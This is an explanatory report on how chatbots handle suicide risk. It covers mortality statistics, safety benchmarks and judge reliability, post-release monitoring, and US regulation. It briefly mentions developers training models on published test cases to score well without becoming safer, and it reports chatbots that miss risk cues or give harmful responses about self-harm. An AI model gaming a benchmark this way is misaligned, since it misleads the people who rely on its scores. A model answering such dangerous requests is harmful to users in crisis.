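The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. If a billion chatbot users were typical of the world's population, the number of suicides among them each year would be

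1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000

even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Real users aren't typical. They include few young children, who almost never die by suicide, and perhaps more people who are lonely or distressed, so the true figure could differ by tens of thousands.

Some of these people will have mentioned suicide to a chatbot before they died. If one in ten did, there would be chat logs mentioning suicide from 9,000 people a year whose deaths no chatbot had caused. A conversation about suicide with ChatGPT shortly before a death is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused it, and what ChatGPT wrote back is better evidence.

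Dividing the 33 coordinated suits by a billion users also wouldn't show that the danger is tiny. Some of those plaintiffs are alive, and none has yet proved a claim. But many deaths never lead to a lawsuit, because a family has to find the chat log, suspect that it mattered and hire a lawyer. Rottenberg's parents learned of her chat log only because a friend asked to see the laptop, and they chose not to sue. Habib's family waited three months for information while Lebanese investigators examined his devices.

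National suicide figures are not sensitive enough to settle the matter either, unless the effect is large.

| Effect of chatbots on users' risk | Suicides a year among a billion users | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 81,000 | 9,000 fewer |
| 1% lower | 89,100 | 900 fewer |
| No effect | 90,000 | none |
| 1% higher | 90,900 | 900 more |
| 10% higher | 99,000 | 9,000 more |

Nine hundred extra deaths spread across the world would be lost among ordinary yearly changes and gaps in death registration, though the same number in one place would be a catastrophe. A fall in the total can also conceal harm. If chatbots prevented 2,000 suicides and caused 1,100, there would be 900 fewer deaths overall.

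Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions, though some cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. That is about 0.07% of the patients, but this figure is a poor guide to the true rate because clinicians rarely asked about chatbots and recorded only what patients volunteered. The notes also can't establish cause, since worsening illness may lead a patient to use a chatbot more.

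### People who say a chatbot helped

Some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. The best-known evidence is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* by Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty of them (3%) reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. They had not been asked about this directly, which makes their answers more persuasive than a ticked box would be. One wrote that Replika was almost certainly the only reason they had not ended their life.

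The survey has the opposite bias to the lawsuits. It could include only people who were alive and had kept using Replika, while wrongful-death suits concern only people who died, so neither group represents all users. The survey also had no comparison group, and suicidal crises often pass within hours or days, so some of the 30 would have recovered anyway. The Ash user who left feedback saying that an urge to self-harm had passed might also have recovered anyway. These accounts deserve the same weight as a bereaved parent's belief that a chatbot contributed to a death, because both come from people who know the circumstances well but can't observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

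Other evidence of benefit is indirect. Users with suicidal thoughts reported benefits in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, and symptoms of depression fell in the Therabot trial, which staff monitored. Less depression should reduce suicides in a large enough population, but the trial was much too small to detect this.

Comparing the suicide rates of heavy chatbot users and non-users would be misleading, because distress drives people to use chatbots. Heavy users would have a higher rate even if chatbots were harmless. A fairer study would introduce a new safeguard, such as an improved crisis banner, to a random half of users first and compare the two halves. To have a good chance of detecting a 10% fall in suicide deaths from a rate of 9 per 100,000, each half would need about 17 million people for a year. ChatGPT has more than enough users for that, but OpenAI would have to match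 accounts to death records in many countries to find out who had died, and most users have never agreed to that. A study of suicide attempts or hospital visits could be smaller, since both are much more common than deaths, and it could recruit volunteers who consent to share their medical records.

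## How suicide safety is tested before release

Developers can't run a study of tens of millions of users before releasing a chatbot, so they have it talk to invented users and check its replies against criteria that clinicians helped write. These tests can show how a chatbot behaves, but not what would happen to a real person afterwards.

### Building a test

A developer building a test from Dana's case must decide who writes her messages. Clinicians can write them all in advance, as they did for DistressBench. Every chatbot then receives the same words, which makes the chatbots easy to compare, but the scripted Dana can't react to their replies.

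The developer could instead have a language model play Dana from a written description. This simulated user can answer questions, act annoyed or end the conversation, though perhaps not as a real person would. The developer could also reuse what real people have written, as Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues did with public datasets, but many of those people were writing to a counsellor or a forum rather than to a chatbot.

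The developer must also choose how long the conversation lasts, since a test with a single message could not include all of Dana's hints.

The developer also needs criteria for scoring the conversations and a way to apply them. Scoring by clinicians is slow and expensive. An LLM judge can score thousands of conversations overnight, but clinicians have to check that its scores match the ones they would give.

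Finally, someone has to decide whether the scores are good enough for release. An average can hide a dangerous reply, because a chatbot that replied perfectly in 99 conversations and encouraged suicide in one would still average 99%. A developer could instead fail any model that encourages suicide even once. Most public tests have no pass mark, so others have to decide what counts as passing.

| Test | User's side | Length | Scorer | Result |
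|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistressBench | Messages written by clinicians | Usually one or three user messages | Three LLM judges | A weighted percentage |
| Liu and colleagues' test | Messages written by researchers | Five user messages | Human raters | Suitable help in time, or not |
| VERA-MH | A model playing 100 characters | Up to 30 turns | LLM judges | Twenty percentages |
| K-Bench | A model playing 200 secret cases | Up to 20 turns | One LLM judge | Scores out of 100 |

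### VERA-MH, step by step

VERA-MH, short for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health, is an open-source test from the mental-health company Spring Health. The company released a trial version in October 2025 and revised it after inviting public comments. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 100 invented users, called personas. Thirty have a high suicide risk, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 none. The last group shows whether a chatbot raises the alarm needlessly.

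Each persona also has an age, a clinical history, a recent trigger and a tendency to disclose openly or indirectly. Language models drafted the biographies, and clinicians checked them. A model then plays each persona in two conversations with the chatbot. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team now tells them to write in character and to leave if the chatbot stops being useful. Many do, apparently out of frustration.

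An LLM judge then receives the finished conversation and answers up to 35 questions about it, one at a time. Most are yes-or-no questions about a specific failure. They cover five areas:

- whether the chatbot detected possible risk
- whether it asked questions to confirm the risk
- whether it guided the user to human care
- whether it was supportive
- whether it kept to the limits of what an AI should do

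Within each area, the judge checks for the most dangerous failures first. If it finds a failure, it skips the remaining questions in that area and rates the chatbot either "High Potential for Harm" or "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", depending on the failure. It gives a "Best Practice" rating only if it finds none of the failures.

Dana's chatbot would probably get the worst rating for detecting risk, because it answered her hints with an advertisement, and for confirming risk, because it never asked about suicide. It would also do badly on guiding her to care, since it gave her no helpline she could use. It might still earn "Best Practice" for being supportive, but VERA-MH keeps these ratings separate, so a kind tone wouldn't raise its rating for guiding her to care.

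For each area, the final report gives the percentage of conversations that received each of the three ratings and the percentage rated "Not Relevant", for a total of 20 numbers. This detail is useful, but it makes it hard to tell which of two chatbots is safer.

The "Not Relevant" rating can also hide failures. The judge gives this rating when it finds no sign of suicide risk, and the percentages for the other ratings exclude those conversations. If a hint is so subtle that both the chatbot and the judge miss it, the results omit a conversation that should count as a failure. Checking the excluded conversations against the risk level that clinicians gave the persona would reveal some of these failures.

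### How well clinicians and the judge agree

Spring Health tested the scoring on an earlier version with only ten personas. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three models play each persona in conversations with three chatbots: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Each of the 90 conversations was limited to 20 turns or 4,000 words. Six licensed clinicians rated the conversations, three to each, without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

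The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The clinicians scored 0.77, above the 0.70 that researchers often treat as the minimum for reliable ratings. This means they disagreed about 23% as often as they would have by chance. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 75% of cases.

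When two clinicians disagreed, though, they were often far apart. The most common disagreement, 27.5% of the total, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". This is partly because a different answer to one question in the scoring tree can move a rating from the best to the worst. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health and trained together on the scoring guide, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

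The main LLM judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The clinicians' alpha was 0.77, and it was 0.76 when the researchers treated the judge as one more rater alongside them. The judge had a higher alpha, 0.81, against the clinicians' majority rating, but this doesn't show that it is better than a clinician, because a majority rating smooths out individual quirks. Three other judges had alphas between 0.77 and 0.82 against the majority.

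The judges did less well at the most important task, identifying between 77% and 85% of the ratings that a majority of clinicians had marked "High Potential for Harm". GPT-4o's ratings also seemed to match the clinicians' more closely when users disclosed their thoughts openly and were in imminent danger. If that holds in larger samples, its ratings are least reliable for indirect messages, which chatbots also handle worst.

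The study's results for the chatbots themselves are now mostly of historical interest, but one notable weakness was that the chatbots often did not check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The judge gave the worst rating for this reason in half of the 90 conversations. It found that the chatbot had shared information about possible methods in only two conversations.

### What newer benchmarks add

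*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026) tested 33 models from 14 providers with different instructions and reasoning settings, for a total of 125 configurations. Each configuration went through the same 200 cases, which cover domestic violence and substance misuse as well as suicide risk. The researchers keep the cases secret and developed them partly from the accounts of people who had lived through such crises.

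Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 scored highest. Scores varied much more, from 52 to 96, on a combined measure of how well models recognised and explored risk, where Claude Fable 5 led. Nearly all of this variation came from how well models explored risk, for example by asking how immediate the danger was and what might protect the person. Models averaged 99.8 on recognising and interpreting risk but 79.9 on exploring it, where the weakest scored 22.1.

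VERA-MH and K-Bench use different cases, models and scoring, yet both found that chatbots often fail to ask the questions a clinician would ask. Their agreement makes the finding more convincing than either score alone would. Nepal and colleagues found a similar problem in scripted conversations, where over a quarter of first replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts included no question about safety.

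A high benchmark score applies only to the behaviour the benchmark tests. GPT-5.2 had the best score for suicide on K-Bench, 96.4. In tests by Stamatis and colleagues, it gave harmful responses to 29% of prompts seeking harmful content about suicide and self-harm. The two tests may have used different settings, but their results don't contradict each other, because a chatbot can question a distressed person skilfully and still answer a dangerous request.

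MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released the same month, covers a much broader range of conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and neglected everyday stress, difficult relationships and people supporting someone else. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop the benchmark. An automatically generated brief, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), reports that it contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria. The wider range could reveal chatbots that treat ordinary sadness as a crisis. But because the benchmark covers so many other topics, a good overall score could hide poor results on suicide, so those results need to be reported separately.

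Many of the organisations behind these tests have a commercial interest in the subject. Spring Health paid for the VERA-MH validation study, and all its authors work for the company and own shares in it. OpenAI makes both MentalHealthBench and some of the models it will be used to compare. K-Bench comes mainly from the University of Roehampton and the company Kivira Health, and one of its four lead authors has since joined OpenAI. Another company, mpathic, has a benchmark called mPACT. These interests make it more important that outsiders can check the results, though they don't make the results wrong. Spring Health has published VERA-MH's code, the conversations from its validation study and the clinicians' ratings.

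### Why a good score can mislead

Simulated users may be easier to understand than real ones. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians rated how openly each simulated user had disclosed suicidal thoughts, and their rating matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. Some users seemed more open than intended and others less. A test can't measure how chatbots handle guarded users if the simulator doesn't reliably produce them. When the clinicians' risk rating differed from the persona's, it was lower in 53 of 59 cases, so some conversations meant to test an emergency may have tested something milder.

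Vowels and colleagues compared the language of K-Bench's simulated users with 50 real conversations between people and a chatbot called Amanda, and found considerable overlap. But the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison supports the realism of ordinary conversations and provides little evidence of how a suicidal person would write. Transluce has released a dataset describing how real users discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, which could help other researchers make simulations more realistic.

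Disagreement among clinicians limits how precise any score can be. In the K-Bench study, pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 98% of the time on recognising and interpreting risk, but only 66% of the time on whether suicide risk was absent, low, high or imminent. Test designers can raise agreement by asking narrower questions, but these may leave out the judgement that matters most, such as whether this person needs help tonight. In DistressBench, clinicians barely agreed on that kind of overall judgement.

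K-Bench's LLM judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, but this figure can't be compared directly with VERA-MH's agreement score of 0.81 because it includes matches that would happen by chance. If the right answer is "yes" 95% of the time, two raters who each say "yes" at random 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²).

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report both kinds of figure for a broader test in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Their judge agreed with most of the experts in 83.3% of cases, and its kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.667. Together, these figures mean that chance alone would have produced agreement in about half the cases. K-Bench's figure may also be somewhat too favourable because it comes from the transcripts that the researchers used to calibrate its judge.

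A judge may also share weaknesses with the model it scores. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o agreed most closely with clinicians when it scored its own conversations, but the other judges agreed with clinicians about as closely on those conversations, so this is not clear evidence of favouritism. Bentley and colleagues still advise against having a model judge itself and suggest combining several judges.

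Test cases can also leak into training. A model trained on published cases may do well on them without becoming safer in other conversations. VERA-MH generates new conversations for every run, which makes memorising answers harder, but its personas are public, so a developer could still train a model to handle them. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which selects mental-health conversations from an OpenAI benchmark, has a greater risk of leakage because its conversations are fixed.

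K-Bench avoids most of this risk by withholding its cases and detailed scoring instructions. But this also means outsiders can't check whether a low score comes from a dangerous reply or a questionable criterion. One compromise would be to publish some of the cases and have an independent organisation hold the rest.

VERA-MH and K-Bench are also limited to English, and VERA-MH's personas mainly reflect life in the United States. Translation software may not solve this, because people hint at suicide differently in different languages, and a literal translation can lose the hint or make it explicit. MentalHealthBench covers 19 languages, which is an advantage if people who know each language well have checked the hints and the local services.

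New models often arrive before the results for old ones. When K-Bench appeared with GPT-5.5 at the top, OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-6 Astra. A developer's own results can also come after release. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and published safety results for the update on 27 October, in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Automated tests can shorten the delay. Belli and colleagues estimate that a full run of VERA-MH costs about $220, which any developer could afford before each release. But clinicians still need to recheck these tests, because an automated judge that scored older models accurately may misread the longer or more complex replies of new ones.

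### What a perfect score can prove

If a chatbot passes all 300 of its test conversations, its true failure rate may still be above zero. A chatbot that fails, on average, in 1 of every 100 conversations would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Statisticians use this reasoning to set an upper limit on the failure rate. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of independent tests, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

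p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a chatbot passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of tests to give an upper limit with 95% confidence. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week have ChatGPT conversations that show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a chatbot failed 1% of them, that would be 12,000 people a week.

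| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | People affected, out of 1.2 million a week |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 120 |

The last column shows how many failures the tests can't rule out, not an estimate of how many happen. The row for 60 tests applies to VERA-MH, which has 30 high-risk personas and recommends two conversations with each. A perfect result would be encouraging, but a chatbot that failed one high-risk user in 20 could still pass all 60 by luck.

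The calculation also makes several favourable assumptions. It treats the test cases as a random sample of real conversations, although designers usually choose the cases. Deliberately hard cases may make the limit too high for ordinary users, but it may be too low if the test leaves out some languages, age groups or long conversations. The calculation also assumes that each person has only one relevant conversation and that the released product is the same as the tested one.

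The tests must also be independent. If the same persona always produced the same result, running it twice would add no information, so the 60 conversations would count as only 30 and the limit would double to about 10%. For the same reason, a developer can't reach 3,000 useful tests by running 30 personas 100 times each. At VERA-MH's price of roughly $1.10 per conversation, 3,000 would cost about $3,300, so the harder task is creating enough different cases and having clinicians check them.

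Finally, the scorer must catch every failure. If it catches a proportion s, the rule becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (s × n)

If a judge catches 80% of failures, about the share the VERA-MH judges caught for the worst ratings, finding no failures in 300 tests is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.25%, or 15,000 people a week. Even with a perfect judge, one failure in 300 tests would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

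A failure could be anything from omitting a helpline to encouraging suicide. Developers need a separate calculation for each type, because a rate that might be tolerable for awkward replies would be unacceptable for replies that encourage suicide. The rarest and most dangerous failures need the most tests.

### Why testing has to continue after release

Tests before release can find common failures without exposing anyone in crisis to them. They also allow fair comparisons because, as Transluce points out, researchers can run the same simulated user with many models, while no two real users have the same conversation. But tests can't include every kind of user, and even a very low failure rate produces many failures in a product with a billion users.

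A developer can limit the danger by releasing a new version to a small share of users first. If 1% of ChatGPT's users received it, about 12,000 of the 1.2 million people would use it each week. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 12 of them would get a bad reply. If reviewers checked a random 3,000 of the 12,000 conversations, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The company could then stop the release before the other 99% of users received it. Reviewers would need strict privacy rules, and some users would still have received a bad reply.

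Monitoring also covers parts of the product that many tests leave out. VERA-MH tests the model's text through a developer interface, so it can't show whether a crisis banner appeared or a trusted contact received an alert. Companies also change these features and the model's instructions between model releases, and small changes can have unexpected effects. K-Bench compared 61 pairs of configurations that differed only in whether the model was told to act as a warm source of emotional support. The instructions lowered the score for recognising and exploring risk in 37 pairs and raised it in 24, though the average change was close to zero.

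Test results sometimes differ from results in real use. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in simulated conversations but not with real users. The test may have been unrealistically hard, or the monitoring of real users may have missed something. A company with only one of these results would not have known to investigate.

When monitoring finds a new kind of failure, clinicians can remove the personal details and turn it into a test case for the next version. The Ash audit's example of a user who wrote in a private code would make a good test case, since few designers would have thought of it.

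Monitoring that relies on classifiers will miss the messages the classifiers miss. If Dana had closed the app after receiving the advertisement, her conversation would have contained no explicit mention of suicide and no complaint. To find it, someone would have to review conversations the software had marked as safe, as the psychologists did in the Ash audit.

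## Medical-device rules and chatbot laws

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to run tests like VERA-MH. In the United States, companies that sell software to treat depression generally have to meet requirements set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. These requirements don't apply to general-purpose chatbots, even if far more depressed people use them. Several states have laws that partly fill this gap, usually by requiring referrals to a crisis line or by restricting who may offer therapy.

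### How intended use decides what is a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) applies this test to psychiatric conditions. The FDA infers this intent mainly from the maker's labels, advertising and other public statements, so how a company markets a program can determine whether it is a device.

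Suppose three companies sell identical chatbots. One advertises its chatbot as a treatment for major depression, another as a way to unwind after a stressful day, and the third as an assistant for any task. The depression treatment is a medical device. The stress reliever is probably a wellness product. Congress changed the definition of a device in 2016 to exclude software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, and the FDA's policy is to leave low-risk wellness products alone. The third company makes no health claim. Someone with depression could have the same conversation with each chatbot, but only the company that advertised a treatment would have to give the FDA evidence.

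Most AI mental-health tools on the market are outside FDA regulation, according to *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Their makers have a reason to advertise help with "stress" where many users would say "depression", because naming a medical condition could bring a tool under FDA regulation.

There is good reason to consider the maker's intention. People in despair also turn to diaries and search engines, which would need FDA review if use alone made something a medical device. But a diary's manufacturer doesn't know what its customers write, whereas OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning and trains the model to respond to them.

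The FDA's wellness exemption also may not apply to purpose-built chatbots, because it covers only low-risk products. It is hard to call a chatbot low-risk when its maker expects suicidal users and has built a classifier to detect them. In *Paranoid Android*, the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory asks whether the FDA should regulate mental-health chatbots as devices, including those marketed for coaching or emotional support.

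### The FDA committee's imaginary patient

The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. Ami Bhatt, who chaired the meeting, began by saying that the committee would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee's advice therefore doesn't directly concern the products most people use, including ChatGPT and companion chatbots whose makers don't claim to treat any condition.

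The committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The patient in the example had repeatedly refused therapy and would use the chatbot alone at home.

The members' advice touched on all three failures in Dana's conversation. They wanted developers to find out when a device misses cues that a human therapist would notice, and to account for false negatives in their statistics. They warned that a chatbot might worsen symptoms, including self-harm, or encourage an unhealthy attachment. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient before prescribing the chatbot and to agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. Developers could add a button that connects the patient to more help, including emergency services, with one tap.

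The FDA's summary also describes a higher standard of evidence than most chatbot studies meet. The committee doubted that a waiting list, which the Therabot trial used, was a suitable comparison. It wanted participants who resembled real patients, but many trials exclude people with suicidal thoughts. When the FDA changed the example to an over-the-counter chatbot that would diagnose users itself, members asked for long trials by independent investigators. They also suggested testing whether such a chatbot did as well as one with human involvement. The Therabot trial could not test this because staff monitored everyone who used the chatbot.

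The advice sets no minimum sensitivity for detecting suicide risk and doesn't cover what should happen when a patient in danger never taps the button. It also doesn't bind the FDA or any company.

The FDA had authorised no generative AI device for mental health when the committee met, though it had cleared apps that treat depression with fixed lessons, such as Rejoyn in 2024. No prominent authorisation of a generative AI device has followed. The law firm Sidley wrote in *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) that the agency was "just beginning" to develop its approach to these products. In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot that lets selected companies offer digital devices to Medicare patients before full authorisation, while they collect evidence. The pilot includes behavioural health but is not specifically for chatbots. In January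 2026 the agency revised its guidance on wellness products, mainly for wearable sensors. Neither the pilot nor the guidance requires a general-purpose chatbot to detect or respond to suicide risk.

### California's crisis protocol

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots whether or not a company makes medical claims about them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a "companion chatbot" as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance.

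It is unclear whether ChatGPT meets the definition. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) argues that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because a product can meet social needs without being sold as a companion. But an analysis for the California Legislature contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with products that companies explicitly market as companions. A company could cite that contrast to argue that lawmakers had only products marketed as companions in mind. The exemption for video games is clearer. It applies only to bots that can't discuss mental health or other subjects unrelated to the game, so it would not protect the maker of a game character that talks to a child about suicide.

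The operator of a companion chatbot may not let it talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

If Dana had lived in Sacramento, where 988 works, a banner with that number would probably have satisfied SB 243's referral requirement when she wrote that she had been thinking about ending her life, even though the chatbot's reply offered only sympathy and sleep tips. The law addresses failures to refer users to crisis services and responses that add something harmful, but it does not require the chatbot to ask about safety, suggest a way to get through the night or keep talking. It is also unclear whether Dana had "expressed" suicidal ideation when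 she asked for help with the dog, because the statute doesn't define the word and a company could argue that a hint is not enough.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The office will publish the data. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would also have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation occurred and whether the user or the chatbot raised it, and to undergo regular outside audits. The final law requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but does not require them to report the results.

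Readers can learn very little about missed signals from a count of referrals. If 500 of a million ChatGPT messages show signs of suicide risk and every flag triggers a referral, the count shows how many messages were flagged, but not how many of the 500 were missed.

| Detector | At-risk messages missed | Referrals reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 99% | 25 | 10,470 |
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 99% | 250 | 10,245 |
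| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 99.9% | 25 | about 1,475 |

A detector that missed ten times as many at-risk messages would lower the referral count by only 2%, because nearly all the referrals are false alarms. Reducing the false alarms would cut the count by 86%, which might make it look as if the company had stopped helping people. The published figures will be useful only if the office also learns how many referrals were needed and how many at-risk users never received one.

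SB 243 lets people sue if a violation injured them. They can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Because of the minimum award, plaintiffs don't have to put a dollar value on the injury, but they still have to show that the violation caused it.

### Adam's Law

In September 2026 California added stricter rules for users under 18 through SB 1119, or Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, whose parents' lawsuit against OpenAI is still pending. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July.

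In 2025 the legislature passed AB 1064, a stricter bill than SB 243. It would have kept any companion chatbot from minors if it was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other behaviours. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and promised to build on SB 243 instead. A developer would have struggled to prove that it complied with AB 1064, since even 3,000 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand conversations.

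Adam's Law, whose enacted text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), instead requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to consider suicide, discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern, or encouraging the child to hide their use of the chatbot. Several families have alleged failures of this kind in lawsuits. Operators must also assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and cite the public benchmarks they consulted. The law does not specify which tests to use or what score is good enough.

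If an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline, or do both. The parental alert is not an option if it would risk serious harm to the child. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents, but the statute lets them choose the helpline connection instead.

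The choice has some merit, because a parent can be part of the danger and many children have no linked account. But it lets a company with unreliable parental alerts comply by adding a button that works only if the child presses it.

A more serious weakness is that this duty begins only once the operator determines that the child is in danger, so if the classifier misses the child's messages, the operator does not have to alert anyone or provide the direct connection. The risk assessment and later audits might expose a poor classifier, but the emergency clause itself gives companies no reason to improve one.

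The law requires operators to switch off persistent memory for children by default, which could have prevented a chatbot from connecting signs of risk in separate conversations. However, the definition of persistent memory excludes information necessary for the child's safety, so OpenAI could probably keep using its safety summaries. Default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day would also prevent some of the very long conversations in which safeguards may weaken. But these limits might cut a child off in the middle of a conversation about suicide, and the statute contains no explicit exception for that.

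Operators must determine users' ages or apply the main child protections to everyone. SB 243 did not specify how operators should tell minors from adults, the law firm Epstein Becker Green noted in *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. Under Adam's Law, apps will rely mainly on an age signal from the phone's operating system. For websites, California's proposed standard would not accept a user's own statement of age, Eichen and Leong explain. That should help keep ChatGPT from treating children's accounts as adult, a problem the Youth AI Safety Institute found. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation and covers any publicly available conversational AI service.

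The first independent audits are due by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that probably includes most makers of companion apps, are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, although a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years and notify a parent if practicable. This may make it easier for families to find out what the chatbot wrote.

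When Adam's Law takes effect in January, it deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. The replacement rules don't apply until July. As the text stands, neither set of rules will apply for six months, though the crisis protocol for users of all ages continues.

### New York's duty to detect

New York's law on AI companions has been in force since 5 November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol with "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation", according to the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025). The protocol must also refer users to a crisis service when it detects suicidal thoughts. This law is stronger than California's on missed signals because it explicitly requires detection. If a companion chatbot's classifier regularly missed indirect statements, the state could argue that the operator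 had not made a reasonable effort.

The law covers fewer products, though. To count as an AI companion, a product must be designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and carrying on a dialogue about personal matters. All three features appear to be necessary. Products designed and marketed primarily for research, technical assistance or efficiency are exempt. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT lacks one of the three features or qualifies for the exemption, and a company could try to avoid the law by building a companion that does not ask unprompted questions about emotions.

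The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. Users cannot sue under the law, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Operators must remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The reminder may help someone who has come to believe in the relationship, but it does nothing for a user like Dana, who knew she was talking to software.

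The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) is meant to protect minors who use chatbots, but it could make suicide risk harder to detect. It would prohibit several features, including encouragement to keep secrets. It would also prohibit using information about a minor's mental health from more than 12 hours earlier or from any previous session, so a chatbot could not connect what a teenager disclosed on Monday with an ambiguous request on Tuesday. Unprompted questions about a minor's emotions would be banned if they went beyond a direct response. If a teenager had asked for the same advertisement as Dana, a company might worry that its chatbot would break the law by asking what the teenager meant by not being around. A safety exception like the one in California's definition of memory would solve both problems.

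### Limits on AI therapy in Illinois, Nevada and Utah

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so a general-purpose chatbot may remain available while a product marketed as a therapist must be withdrawn.

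The act does not require chatbots to recognise a suicidal user or provide a helpline. It prevents some inadequate responses by keeping certain products off the market, but a chatbot that is still allowed can miss every sign of suicide risk without breaking it.

The Illinois law may even make it harder for clinics to detect suicide risk. Licensed professionals in the state may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but may not allow it to "detect emotions or mental states" or communicate therapeutically with clients. A therapist could have difficulty legally using software that flags suicidal messages between sessions, even if the therapist read every alert. The law has no exception for FDA-authorised chatbots, so a future authorisation might lead to a dispute over whether federal or state law prevails.

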